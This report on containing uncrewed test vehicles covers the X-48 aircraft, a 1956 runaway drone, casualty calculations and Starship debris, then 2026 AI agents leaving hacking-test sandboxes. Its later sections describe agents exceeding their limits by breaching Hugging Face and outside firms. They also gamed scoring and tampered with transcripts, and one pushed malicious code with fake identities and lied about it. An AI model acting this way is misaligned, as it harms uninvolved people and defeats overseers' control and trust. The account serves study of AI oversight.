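| Control beyond the angle of maximum lift | 3° | 2° |
| Flights for limiter assaults | 5 | None |

Engineers expected the X-48C's new shape to handle differently, so they changed the software and its limiters to suit. Frank Batteas, NASA's pilot on the program, noticed very little difference. The team had planned limiter assaults for the X-48C as well, but ended the program without doing them. As a result, there was weaker evidence that the limiters would hold on the X-48C, even though its quieter shape was closer to what NASA wanted from a future airliner.

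### What a slow model could not show

The X-48B's top speed was 118 knots, about a fifth of the speed of sound. An airliner cruises much closer to the speed of sound, where shock waves can change its drag and the effect of its controls. In *Blended-Wing-Body Transonic Aerodynamics*, Carter, Vicroy and Patel studied flight at these higher speeds using a 2-percent-scale model in wind tunnels.

Even at low speed, the X-48 did not fully match the full-size aircraft. In the same air, its Reynolds number was only about 2.5 percent of the full-size aircraft's, compared with 23 percent for the F-15 model, and stalls can be sensitive to Reynolds number. The X-48B agreed closely with its wind-tunnel models, but all of them were small, so that agreement is weaker evidence about the full-size aircraft than it seems.

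Vicroy identified two main challenges, which were flight control and making the cabin strong enough without adding too much weight. An ordinary fuselage is a tube, and air pressure inside it stretches the wall evenly, as in a balloon. The wide cabin of a blended wing has flatter walls, which the pressure tends to bend outward. The X-48 had no pressurized cabin, so of the two challenges it could test only flight control.

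The X-48's structure was also unlike an airliner's. Cosentino notes that small research aircraft tend to be overbuilt and so heavier than necessary. A full-size wing bends more slowly, in ways that may disturb the control system, and the X-48's carbon-fiber shell could not reproduce this bending.

The scaling rules also imply that a full-size control surface needs several thousand times as much power to make the corresponding movement. The X-48B's small electric actuators could move its surfaces quickly enough to keep it steady near the stall. An airliner's designers have to show that its actuators can do the same without requiring too heavy a power system.

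### JetZero's full-size demonstrator

Engineers had wanted a crewed demonstrator from the beginning. Before it merged with Boeing in 1997, McDonnell Douglas hoped to build one at 24 percent of full size. Around 2017, NASA proposed a half-size one that would fly in the second half of 2023, but received less money than it requested.

JetZero, a company in Long Beach, California, is building a full-size blended-wing aircraft called Jet1, the demonstrator for a planned 250-seat airliner, the Z4. Scaled Composites is assembling Jet1 in Mojave. According to AIN's *FAA Funds JetZero Study of Top-mounted Engine Airflow* (2026), Jet1 was 40 percent complete in June 2026, and JetZero plans to fly it in the last quarter of 2027. The company hopes to put the Z4 into service in the early 2030s.

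JetZero was still changing the design of its blended-wing demonstrator in 2026. Aviation Week's *JetZero Reveals Revised BWB Design As Demonstrator Takes Shape* reported key changes and a flight-readiness assessment due at the end of the year. The magazine's *JetZero Begins Engine Retrofit For Jet 1 BWB Demonstrator* reported that work to upgrade the aircraft's two Pratt & Whitney engines was starting in about September.

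The X-48B represented a three-engine Boeing design from the late 1990s with a 240-foot wingspan, so Jet1 will not provide a direct check on the X-48's numbers, as the full-size F-15 did for its model. JetZero's engineers cannot simply scale up the X-48B's stalling angles or limiter settings. They can rely on the more general result that, with suitable software, a pilot could take off, land, lose an engine and go slightly past the stall in an aircraft of this kind. Before 2007, engineers could reasonably suspect that some basic flaw would make that impossible. The X-48 largely settled that question, at least for a small aircraft at low speed.

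Jet1 still has to show that a full-size blended wing flies efficiently near the speed of sound, and that its structure and actuators do not upset its controls. It may also show whether flowing over the body disturbs the air before it reaches the top-mounted engines. The X-48 was poorly equipped to study this; the X-48B's instruments measured only the speed and exhaust temperature of its engines. The US Federal Aviation Administration is giving JetZero $5.3 million for sensors that will measure the airflow at each engine's inlet and just behind its fan.

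JetZero plans to take those measurements during takeoff, climb and cruise, and on the ground in crosswinds. The plan does not include stalls, although the air reaching the engines could be much rougher at a high angle of attack. When Jet1's pilots do approach the stall, they will have the X-48's results to guide them and about 3.4 times as long to react as its remote pilots had, but they will be on board. They are unlikely to spin an aircraft of that size on purpose, so even a successful test program may add nothing to what the X-48 showed about recovery.

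## Keeping a pilotless aircraft inside its range

The test aircraft described so far flew over desert or ocean, where a crash would probably not have hurt anyone on the ground. On August 16, 1956, a US Navy drone turned away from its ocean test range and flew over Los Angeles.

### The runaway of 1956

The drone was an F6F-5K Hellcat, a Second World War fighter that the Navy had converted into a radio-controlled target for missiles. It took off at 11:34 a.m. from Point Mugu, on the coast northwest of Los Angeles. A ground station normally controlled such drones during takeoff, and the crew of another aircraft then guided them over the sea. This one stopped responding to commands and made a climbing turn toward the city. A local history in Cougar News says the cause may have been a failed transmitter on the ground or a broken receiver in the drone.

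The Navy asked the Air Force to shoot the drone down. Two F-89D interceptors took off from nearby Oxnard and caught up with it at 30,000 feet (9,100 meters). Each had 104 unguided rockets and no guns. The crews followed the drone until it reached thinly populated country, but their automatic firing system would not work while they were turning. According to The X-Hunters, a website about aircraft wrecks, this was due to a design fault, and the jets' gun sights had been removed a month earlier because an automatic system did not seem to need them. The crews fired all 208 rockets manually and missed.

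The rockets fell on brush, oil sumps and the town of Palmdale. The next day's Los Angeles Times report, *208 Rockets Fired at Runaway Plane*, describes metal fragments flying through two homes and making 15 holes in a moving car. One fire came within 100 yards of an explosives plant, and the largest was still burning when the newspaper went to press. The U.S. Naval Institute's later *Flightdeck Friday* puts the three main fires at about 350, 150 and 100 acres, a total of roughly 240 hectares. Rocket fragments also destroyed a truck in a canyon just after two men had left it to finish lunch under a tree.

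The drone ran out of fuel and crashed in empty desert, cutting three power lines on the way down. Nobody was hurt, but 175 of the rockets were still missing five days later.

Flying dangerous aircraft without a pilot saves lives. *Crash Course*, a NASA study of accidents to pilotless aircraft (Merlin, 2013), counts more than two dozen crewed research aircraft and prototypes lost between 1943 and 1959, with more than half of those accidents fatal. But a pilot aboard the Hellcat could have turned back out to sea when the radio failed. With no pilot aboard, the missile test instead endangered people in Los Angeles and Palmdale who had not agreed to take part and did not know it was under way.

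Almost all the damage came from the attempt to stop the drone. The attempt was not foolish, though, because the Navy could not know that the aircraft would miss every house, as Merlin pointed out in an interview quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute. The Navy made its mistake earlier. It apparently had no separate way to bring the drone down just after takeoff, when the ocean was close by, so it had to improvise one over a populated area.

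### How a range contains a test

The surest way to contain a test is to use a vehicle that cannot leave the test area. Under US safety rules for commercial rocket launches (eCFR, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* and the sections that follow it), an operator using this method, called physical containment, must show that the vehicle lacks the energy to carry any hazard outside a set area, and must keep the public out of that area. NASA's F-15 model came close to physical containment because it was a glider, but a fueled Hellcat at Point Mugu could easily reach Los Angeles.

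If a vehicle could leave the area, the operator needs limits on its flight path and a way to end the flight if the vehicle crosses one. These limits have to lie well inside the area's boundary. An aircraft flying at 200 meters per second covers a kilometer during a five-second delay, and its wreckage may drift farther. The launch rules require operators to allow for both the delay and the spread of debris.

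Engineers also must decide in advance what the vehicle will do if it loses its radio signal. The F-15 model leveled its wings and then opened its parachutes, while HiMAT's backup system could make the aircraft circle or land. The launch rules require a safety system to end the flight if its tracking data become invalid and the vehicle might cross a limit.

The equipment that ends a flight should be independent of the equipment that controls it. Otherwise, a fault that causes a loss of control may also prevent anyone from ending the flight. When the X-43A's rocket broke up, range control could still set off the destruct charges.

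Ending a flight can also make matters worse by dropping wreckage on people the vehicle would otherwise have passed over. The launch rules require operators to set their limits to avoid this, which would make it hard to justify firing 208 explosive rockets near a town.

### Calculating expected casualties

These defences reduce the risk to the public but cannot remove it, so the launch rules also set a ceiling on *expected casualties*, the average number of people that a flight would be expected to injure seriously or kill. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

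E = Σ (Pᵢ × A × Dᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the probability that the vehicle fails and comes down in place *i*, and Dᵢ is the number of people per square kilometer there. A is the casualty area, the area in which the wreckage would seriously injure or kill anyone present. Σ adds up the results for every place the vehicle could reach. Real calculations also allow for shelter, explosions and different sizes of debris.

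For a US commercial launch, total expected casualties among the public must not exceed 0.0001, or one casualty per 10,000 such launches. The risk to any one person must not exceed one in a million. The total excludes people in aircraft. Instead, the operator must keep aircraft out of any area where the chance of harmful debris hitting one exceeds one in a million.

In this example with invented numbers, an uncrewed jet has a 1 in 100 chance of going out of control during a flight and a casualty area of 1,000 square meters, or 0.001 square kilometers.

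| Where it comes down | Share of failures | Probability per flight | People per square kilometer | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared range | 90% | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Farmland | 9% | 0.0009 | 10 | 0.000009 |
| Town | 1% | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 100% | 0.01 | | 0.000209 |

The total is about twice the ceiling. The town accounts for 96 percent of the total, although only 1 failure in 100 ends there. Making the jet twice as reliable would still leave the total slightly above the ceiling. Moving the flight path so that the jet could reach only farmland would cut the total by about 95 percent.

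Suppose the original jet has a termination device that stops 95 percent of the flights that would otherwise leave the range. Expected casualties fall to about 0.00001, well below the ceiling. But this benefit depends heavily on the device being independent of the aircraft's other systems. If half of the runaways begin with a radio fault and the device depends on the same radio, it will fail in all of those cases, and expected casualties will be about 0.00011, over the ceiling again.

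The probability of failure is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, because a new vehicle has no record. About a third of the rockets in use since 2000 failed on their first flight, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by To Vima. Engineers can also be wrong about a familiar vehicle, as they were about the X-43A's rocket.

The launch rules therefore include a second test that leaves out this probability. Operators calculate how many casualties to expect if a particular failure happens. If the number is more than 0.001, they need either a way to abort the flight or a vehicle with a proven record. In the example, a loss of control would cause about 0.02 casualties on average, 20 times the limit, so the jet would need a termination device no matter how reliable its designers believed the aircraft was.

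### When a safeguard fails

The team behind the X-36, the small tailless jet that flew without a backup control system in 1997, tested its radio link carefully. According to *Flight Testing the X-36*, by its test pilot, Walker, they towed the aircraft along every planned runway to look for gaps in the signal, hung it from a crane to check the antennas, and carried it under a helicopter to the edges of its flying area.

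The link failed on the second flight anyway. The X-36 was about 10 miles (16 kilometers) away at 12,000 feet when the picture filled with static and froze, and a large X appeared on the screen to show that the aircraft was flying itself. It was programmed to turn toward the nearest of several preset points and then follow a route back to a holding position over a dry lakebed. The nearest point was behind it, so it first flew farther from the ground station.

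Walker regained control a few times, but only for seconds. Each time, the aircraft was banking more steeply, well beyond anything the team had tried in flight. The autopilot was also turning much more aggressively than it had in the simulator. A separate NASA range safety display helped the team keep track of the aircraft. When it reached the holding position, Walker regained control for good, and he then landed it.

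Engineers traced the fault to an amplifier for weak radio signals. It had passed its tests at low and high temperatures but lost sensitivity in between. The checks before the first flight had focused on distance and antenna position, so they could easily miss a fault that depended on temperature.

The Hellcat may have had a similar radio fault, but the X-36 had instructions for coping with one. The team had also kept the X-36 below 160 knots so that after a control failure it would probably stay intact and its parachute could save it. The return was still partly luck, because the autopilot had to make turns that nobody had tested in flight.

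A parachute can fail too. On July 10, 1974, after the F-15 model's ninth flight, a helicopter with a crew of four tried to catch it in midair as usual. Merlin describes how the helicopter hooked the smaller parachute above the model, but the main one failed to separate. It dragged on the helicopter and pulled line off the winch until the line broke. The model came down under its parachute on a range at Edwards. The wind then dragged it nearly a quarter of a mile because a faulty part had disabled the switch that should have released the parachute on landing.

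The crew chief had assembled the release mechanism incorrectly, and an inspector had missed the mistake. Investigators also blamed the manufacturer for a design that allowed incorrect installation, and they faulted instructions that were scattered over several documents. The empty land beneath the model still protected the public when the parachutes failed, but it did not protect the helicopter crew, who did not use their emergency cable cutter.

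Treating an aircraft as expendable can encourage mistakes like these. The X-36's managers described the aircraft as expendable to make sure their superiors understood the risks, and Walker called this perhaps the most aggravating part of the program. He could accept a loss caused by the lack of a backup system, but not one caused by poor preparation.

### Starship debris over the Caribbean

Starship is a rocket more than 400 feet (120 meters) tall that SpaceX has been testing without a crew. On January 16, 2025, its seventh test flight took off from Texas and headed over the Caribbean. Vibrations stronger than any in ground tests caused propellant leaks and a fire, and SpaceX lost contact with the upper stage a little over eight minutes into the flight.

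According to the company's account, reprinted in SatNews' *New year. New ship. New lessons* (2025), the onboard safety system was functioning when contact was lost and later triggered by itself. The upper stage broke up about three minutes after the loss of contact. The safety system therefore seems to have worked, but wreckage still landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, confirmed one report of minor damage to a vehicle and no injuries.

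SpaceX first said that any surviving debris would have fallen in the "designated hazard area" (Scientific American, *SpaceX Starship Explosion Likely Caused by Propellant Leak, Elon Musk Says*). The next day the FAA said it had activated a debris response area, which it did only when debris was falling outside the closed hazard areas (Via Satellite, 2025).

The FAA's *Debris Response Areas* explains that controllers close a hazard area before launch, but clear a response area only after something has gone wrong. SpaceX later said that all the debris had fallen within the response area. That may well be true, but aircraft had been free to fly there until the rocket failed.

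Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026), in *We’re Too Close to the Debris*, used flight data to identify a Delta airliner and 20 other aircraft that appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the danger zone. They called the pilots and passengers "unwitting participants" in the test. The airspace stayed closed for 86 minutes.

The Journal's investigation, based on FAA documents, found that three flights carrying about 450 people crossed the zone, two of them after declaring fuel emergencies. Two other aircraft came too close together, and a controller had to intervene to prevent a collision. Controllers in Miami first heard about the explosion from pilots who could see the debris. The FAA activated the zone four minutes after the rocket's data began to cut out, but SpaceX took another 15 minutes to confirm that the rocket was breaking up. The zone covered only US airspace with radar, so aircraft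 could still fly in the foreign airspace it left out.

SpaceX called the Journal's report misleading and said no aircraft had been at risk. Iberia said its flight crossed after all the debris had fallen. Outsiders cannot check these claims properly because neither SpaceX nor the FAA has published a map of where the debris fell. Vogell and Philip obtained a heavily redacted report in which SpaceX described using tourists' videos to help track the pieces (*Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, 2026).

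### The regulator's response

The FAA ordered an investigation but let SpaceX launch again on March 6, 2025, before the investigation was finished. The FAA had closed the gap in foreign airspace by then. That rocket also exploded, and aircraft again had to avoid falling debris.

For the ninth flight, in May, the FAA made SpaceX revise its safety analysis. According to Wccftech's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*, the agency said the new version covered the exposed population, the probability of failure and the behavior of debris, which are much the same factors as in the casualty formula. The length of the area closed to aircraft grew from about 885 nautical miles to 1,600 (2,960 kilometers), and the launch had to avoid busy hours.

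Starship's ninth flight also failed, but the FAA reported that all the debris landed inside the hazard areas. One aircraft diverted and controllers held another for 24 minutes. This result is good evidence for clearing a large area beforehand instead of emptying it in a hurry. Clearing the area also put more of the test's burden on other people. ProPublica reported before the launch that the closure could affect 175 flights, and that the main airport in the Turks and Caicos would have to shut during the launch window. British officials had asked the United States to consider moving the launch or changing the rocket's path. The FAA approved the flight, and had already raised its limit on Starship launches from 5 a year to 25.

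In August 2025 the agency suspended a safety review of rocket debris, saying most of the panel's recommendations were already being carried out. But in January 2026 it issued a safety alert warning that launches could "significantly reduce safety" for aircraft. According to ProPublica, this was the first of about 245 such alerts in two decades to address the danger.

Then, on June 8, 2026, the FAA removed a limit on how many aircraft could cross the outer parts of hazard areas. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that the limit had been 6,412 a year, chosen to give 95 percent confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. Aircraft still may not enter the most dangerous parts.

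The old limit corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 10 million per crossing. At 6,412 crossings a year, there would be about 513,000 crossings in 80 years, with a 5 percent chance of at least one fatal accident. With ten times as many crossings a year and the same risk per crossing, the chance would reach 5 percent in eight years.

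## The OpenAI test agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents got out of an OpenAI test because they had searched for a way out, unlike the Hellcat drone that left its range in 1956 because of a radio fault. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to do this and did not find out for about a week.

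### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a specified flaw, and the agent has to turn that flaw into a working attack. To prove the attack works, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure its models' maximum hacking ability.

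Some of the tasks were impossible. In one, the program discarded everything the flaw affected, so the flaw could never have revealed the flag. The test's developers had not intended this, and it can be hard to tell whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the developers estimate 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

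The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents were therefore more than 40 times as likely to discuss a previously unsolved task as a solved one. Some of the 198 may have been very hard rather than impossible, but the figures strongly suggest that agents turned to one another when they were stuck.

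About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborative. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. Some agents had large enough computing budgets to run for days. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the others.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a closed-off virtual computer, and did not intend agents on different tasks to communicate. Because agents often need to install software packages, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. When an agent requested a package, the store fetched it from the internet. This seemed safer than letting containers contact public sites directly. However, many agents shared the store, and it did not hide one user's activity from another.

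Agents began misusing the store well before the attack. On May 12, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. The next day, others began finding such notes and writing their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around then.

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the store. A security alert the next day led responders to the ExploitGym test and the improvised message board, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. By July 4 the agents were so active that the store crashed. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken it over. It rebuilt the store, fixed the security flaw they had used, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

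OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff had seen the main warning signs, but the people in charge had not connected them. When HiMAT's canard vibrated, its team found the cause before flying any faster, whereas OpenAI fixed one flaw in the store and went back to the same test.

Training had probably made the behavior more likely. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that models had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing computers outside their tasks. In one training run that contributed to the research model, this probing became more common over time.

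### From a message board to an attack

The rebuilt store came online early on July 6. Less than 48 hours later, agents had found another way through it to the internet. On July 8 they found a new way to leave messages in it. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages on what became the main message board. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all.

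The first messages were mostly requests for help, but the agents soon began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the software. That would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and mistakenly concluded that the program would also check their transcripts (the records of their actions and reasoning) to see how they had got the flag. They spent the next few days trying to get around that check.

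One agent with a large budget coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, while others tried to alter their transcripts or interfere with the scoring. Agents near the end of their budgets took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, sometimes under pressure from other agents. The group developed signals to claim a job, ask others to wait or veto a plan. By July 13, the group still had no general way to fool the check.

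This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. On July 10, an agent found 14 users' login credentials for Hugging Face in a public dataset and shared them on the board. On July 11, agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to read private files and then run their own commands. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

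According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts 17,613 actions by adding up the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline. The agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. Early on July 12, many of them, including the main organizers of the attack, stopped at the same time, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

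### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the set of transcripts was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity.

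Investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had shown interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Scoring was the primary motive for about 60 of the 100 agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

OpenAI's report puts more weight on agents trying to find solutions online. The two motives overlap, and the investigators did not have time to closely check how an AI tool had sorted them. But their reading makes sense, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution to steal.

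The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few refused to join. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. A scan of all the transcripts found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

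At least 20 percent of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained altered entries. The alterations that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scoring program, with little sign that they were trying to fool people.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless those transcripts are separate from the logs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they did not address the discrepancy.

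### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. These limits excluded the earlier training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the later intrusion into its own computers. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that in some decisions about drafting and redactions, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

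The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI tools. Their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. The message count is therefore more reliable than the percentages for motives.

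The investigators also could not run the research model that had led the attack. Just before the investigation began, METR had called for independent researchers to get that kind of access, and access to training data, after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

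### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package store's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model and used material that earlier agents had left in the store.

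OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already found that an attacker had taken some of the same credentials. By then it had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate.

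OpenAI already had programs that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it had not run them on these tests. It had a reason to turn off the filters, which would have blocked the hacking it wanted to measure, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have blocked it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after studying this attack.

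### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package store from the test environment, and shut down the research model. It now requires stronger sandboxes for high-risk work, with two independent layers of network controls. It also requires monitoring in training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

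In June, OpenAI let the test continue after staff traced an alert to it. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The launch rules take a similar approach to invalid tracking data.

OpenAI is also training its models to recognize broken tasks and stop. In early experiments, it found that the instructions and software it uses for customers made its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But with tens of thousands of agents running at once, a few might still try, and one agent's message had been enough to start the main board.

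### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude broke into the systems of three outside organizations in six of those runs.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. Claude's task was to find a flag on another machine, and the instructions did not limit where it could look.

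| Model | Runs | What it did | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target | Recognized the company as real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
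| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

These runs were only about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed, but the earliest incidents dated back to April and nobody had noticed them. The two affected organizations Anthropic could reach had not detected the break-ins either. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began the review.

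Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models behaved best, but cautioned that three separate incidents were not enough to establish a trend. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' goals. That explanation fits the open connection better than it fits the behavior of Opus 4.7, which recognized the real company in all four runs and still did not stop.

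In a later update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it did not see the incidents as only operational issues. It also admitted it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and added checks that sandboxes are sealed, clearer limits in its instructions, and monitoring that can intervene during a test.

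### Lawsuits and inquiries

US states responded first. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On August 24, Alabama announced that it had subpoenaed the company (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

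California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance." The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

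California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own timeline partly supports this. Agents had reached the internet in May, and some had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, although OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack. Staff knew about some of the unauthorized internet access at the time. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would work together.

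The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

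As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip into January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 5 that neither company had commented publicly on the possible cases.

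### A way out through the package store

Anthropic's models used a connection left open by accident, but OpenAI's agents got out through a package store that the company had provided on purpose. The agents needed packages for their work, and the store needed internet access to fetch them. As Dubach puts it, "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." The Hellcat posed a similar problem, because the fuel it needed to serve as a target could also take it to Los Angeles.

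Closing one hole in the store kept the agents off the internet for less than two days, because the store remained in place and connected. OpenAI has now removed it from the test environment. The company's new rules let high-risk workloads use a service that supplies stored copies of internet content when a task requires it. The agents will be able to send requests to that service too, so it has to be secure against them.

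## The UK cyber test with an open internet connection

OpenAI's agents had to find a security hole to reach the internet. That same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new AI models, deliberately gave its agents an open connection. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, some of these agents used it to target people who had nothing to do with the test.

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge such as retrieving a flag. Like OpenAI, the institute had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking. It counted 19 actions that went beyond the test, spread across 10 of the runs.

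| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure of nine runs for Mythos 5. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate attacks. The clean runs are weak evidence about the other five models, because a model that misbehaved in 5 percent of runs would still have about a 10 percent chance of completing 44 runs without incident.

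### The attempt on a real project

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent in the worst case first tried permitted methods. When those failed, it concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and searched there for a project to attack. It chose a real developer's project without properly checking whether the target used it.

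The agent proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, to accept the change. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious. The agent called the code a mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to put it back. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

The agent also left public messages inviting other agents on the same challenge to work with it. Later agents found the messages and reused what it had left behind.

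UK AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people staying alert. Those people, like the residents of Palmdale when the Navy's drone flew over in 1956, did not know they were taking part in a test.

### Why the institute does not call it an escape

Each agent ran in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems. The institute says that no agent tried to break out of this sandbox or attack those systems, and that the agents reached GitHub through a connection it had given them. According to XenoSpectrum's account of Anthropic's later analysis, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six of eight other runs that Anthropic examined. This slightly complicates the institute's first claim. If the computer was the agent's own machine, the guessing was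 not an attempt to leave it, but it was not ordinary work on the challenge either.

The institute is right that there was no security flaw to fix, but its sandbox protected only the institute, and the public had no similar protection. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the agents had no network sandboxing. Since the filters were also off, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising."

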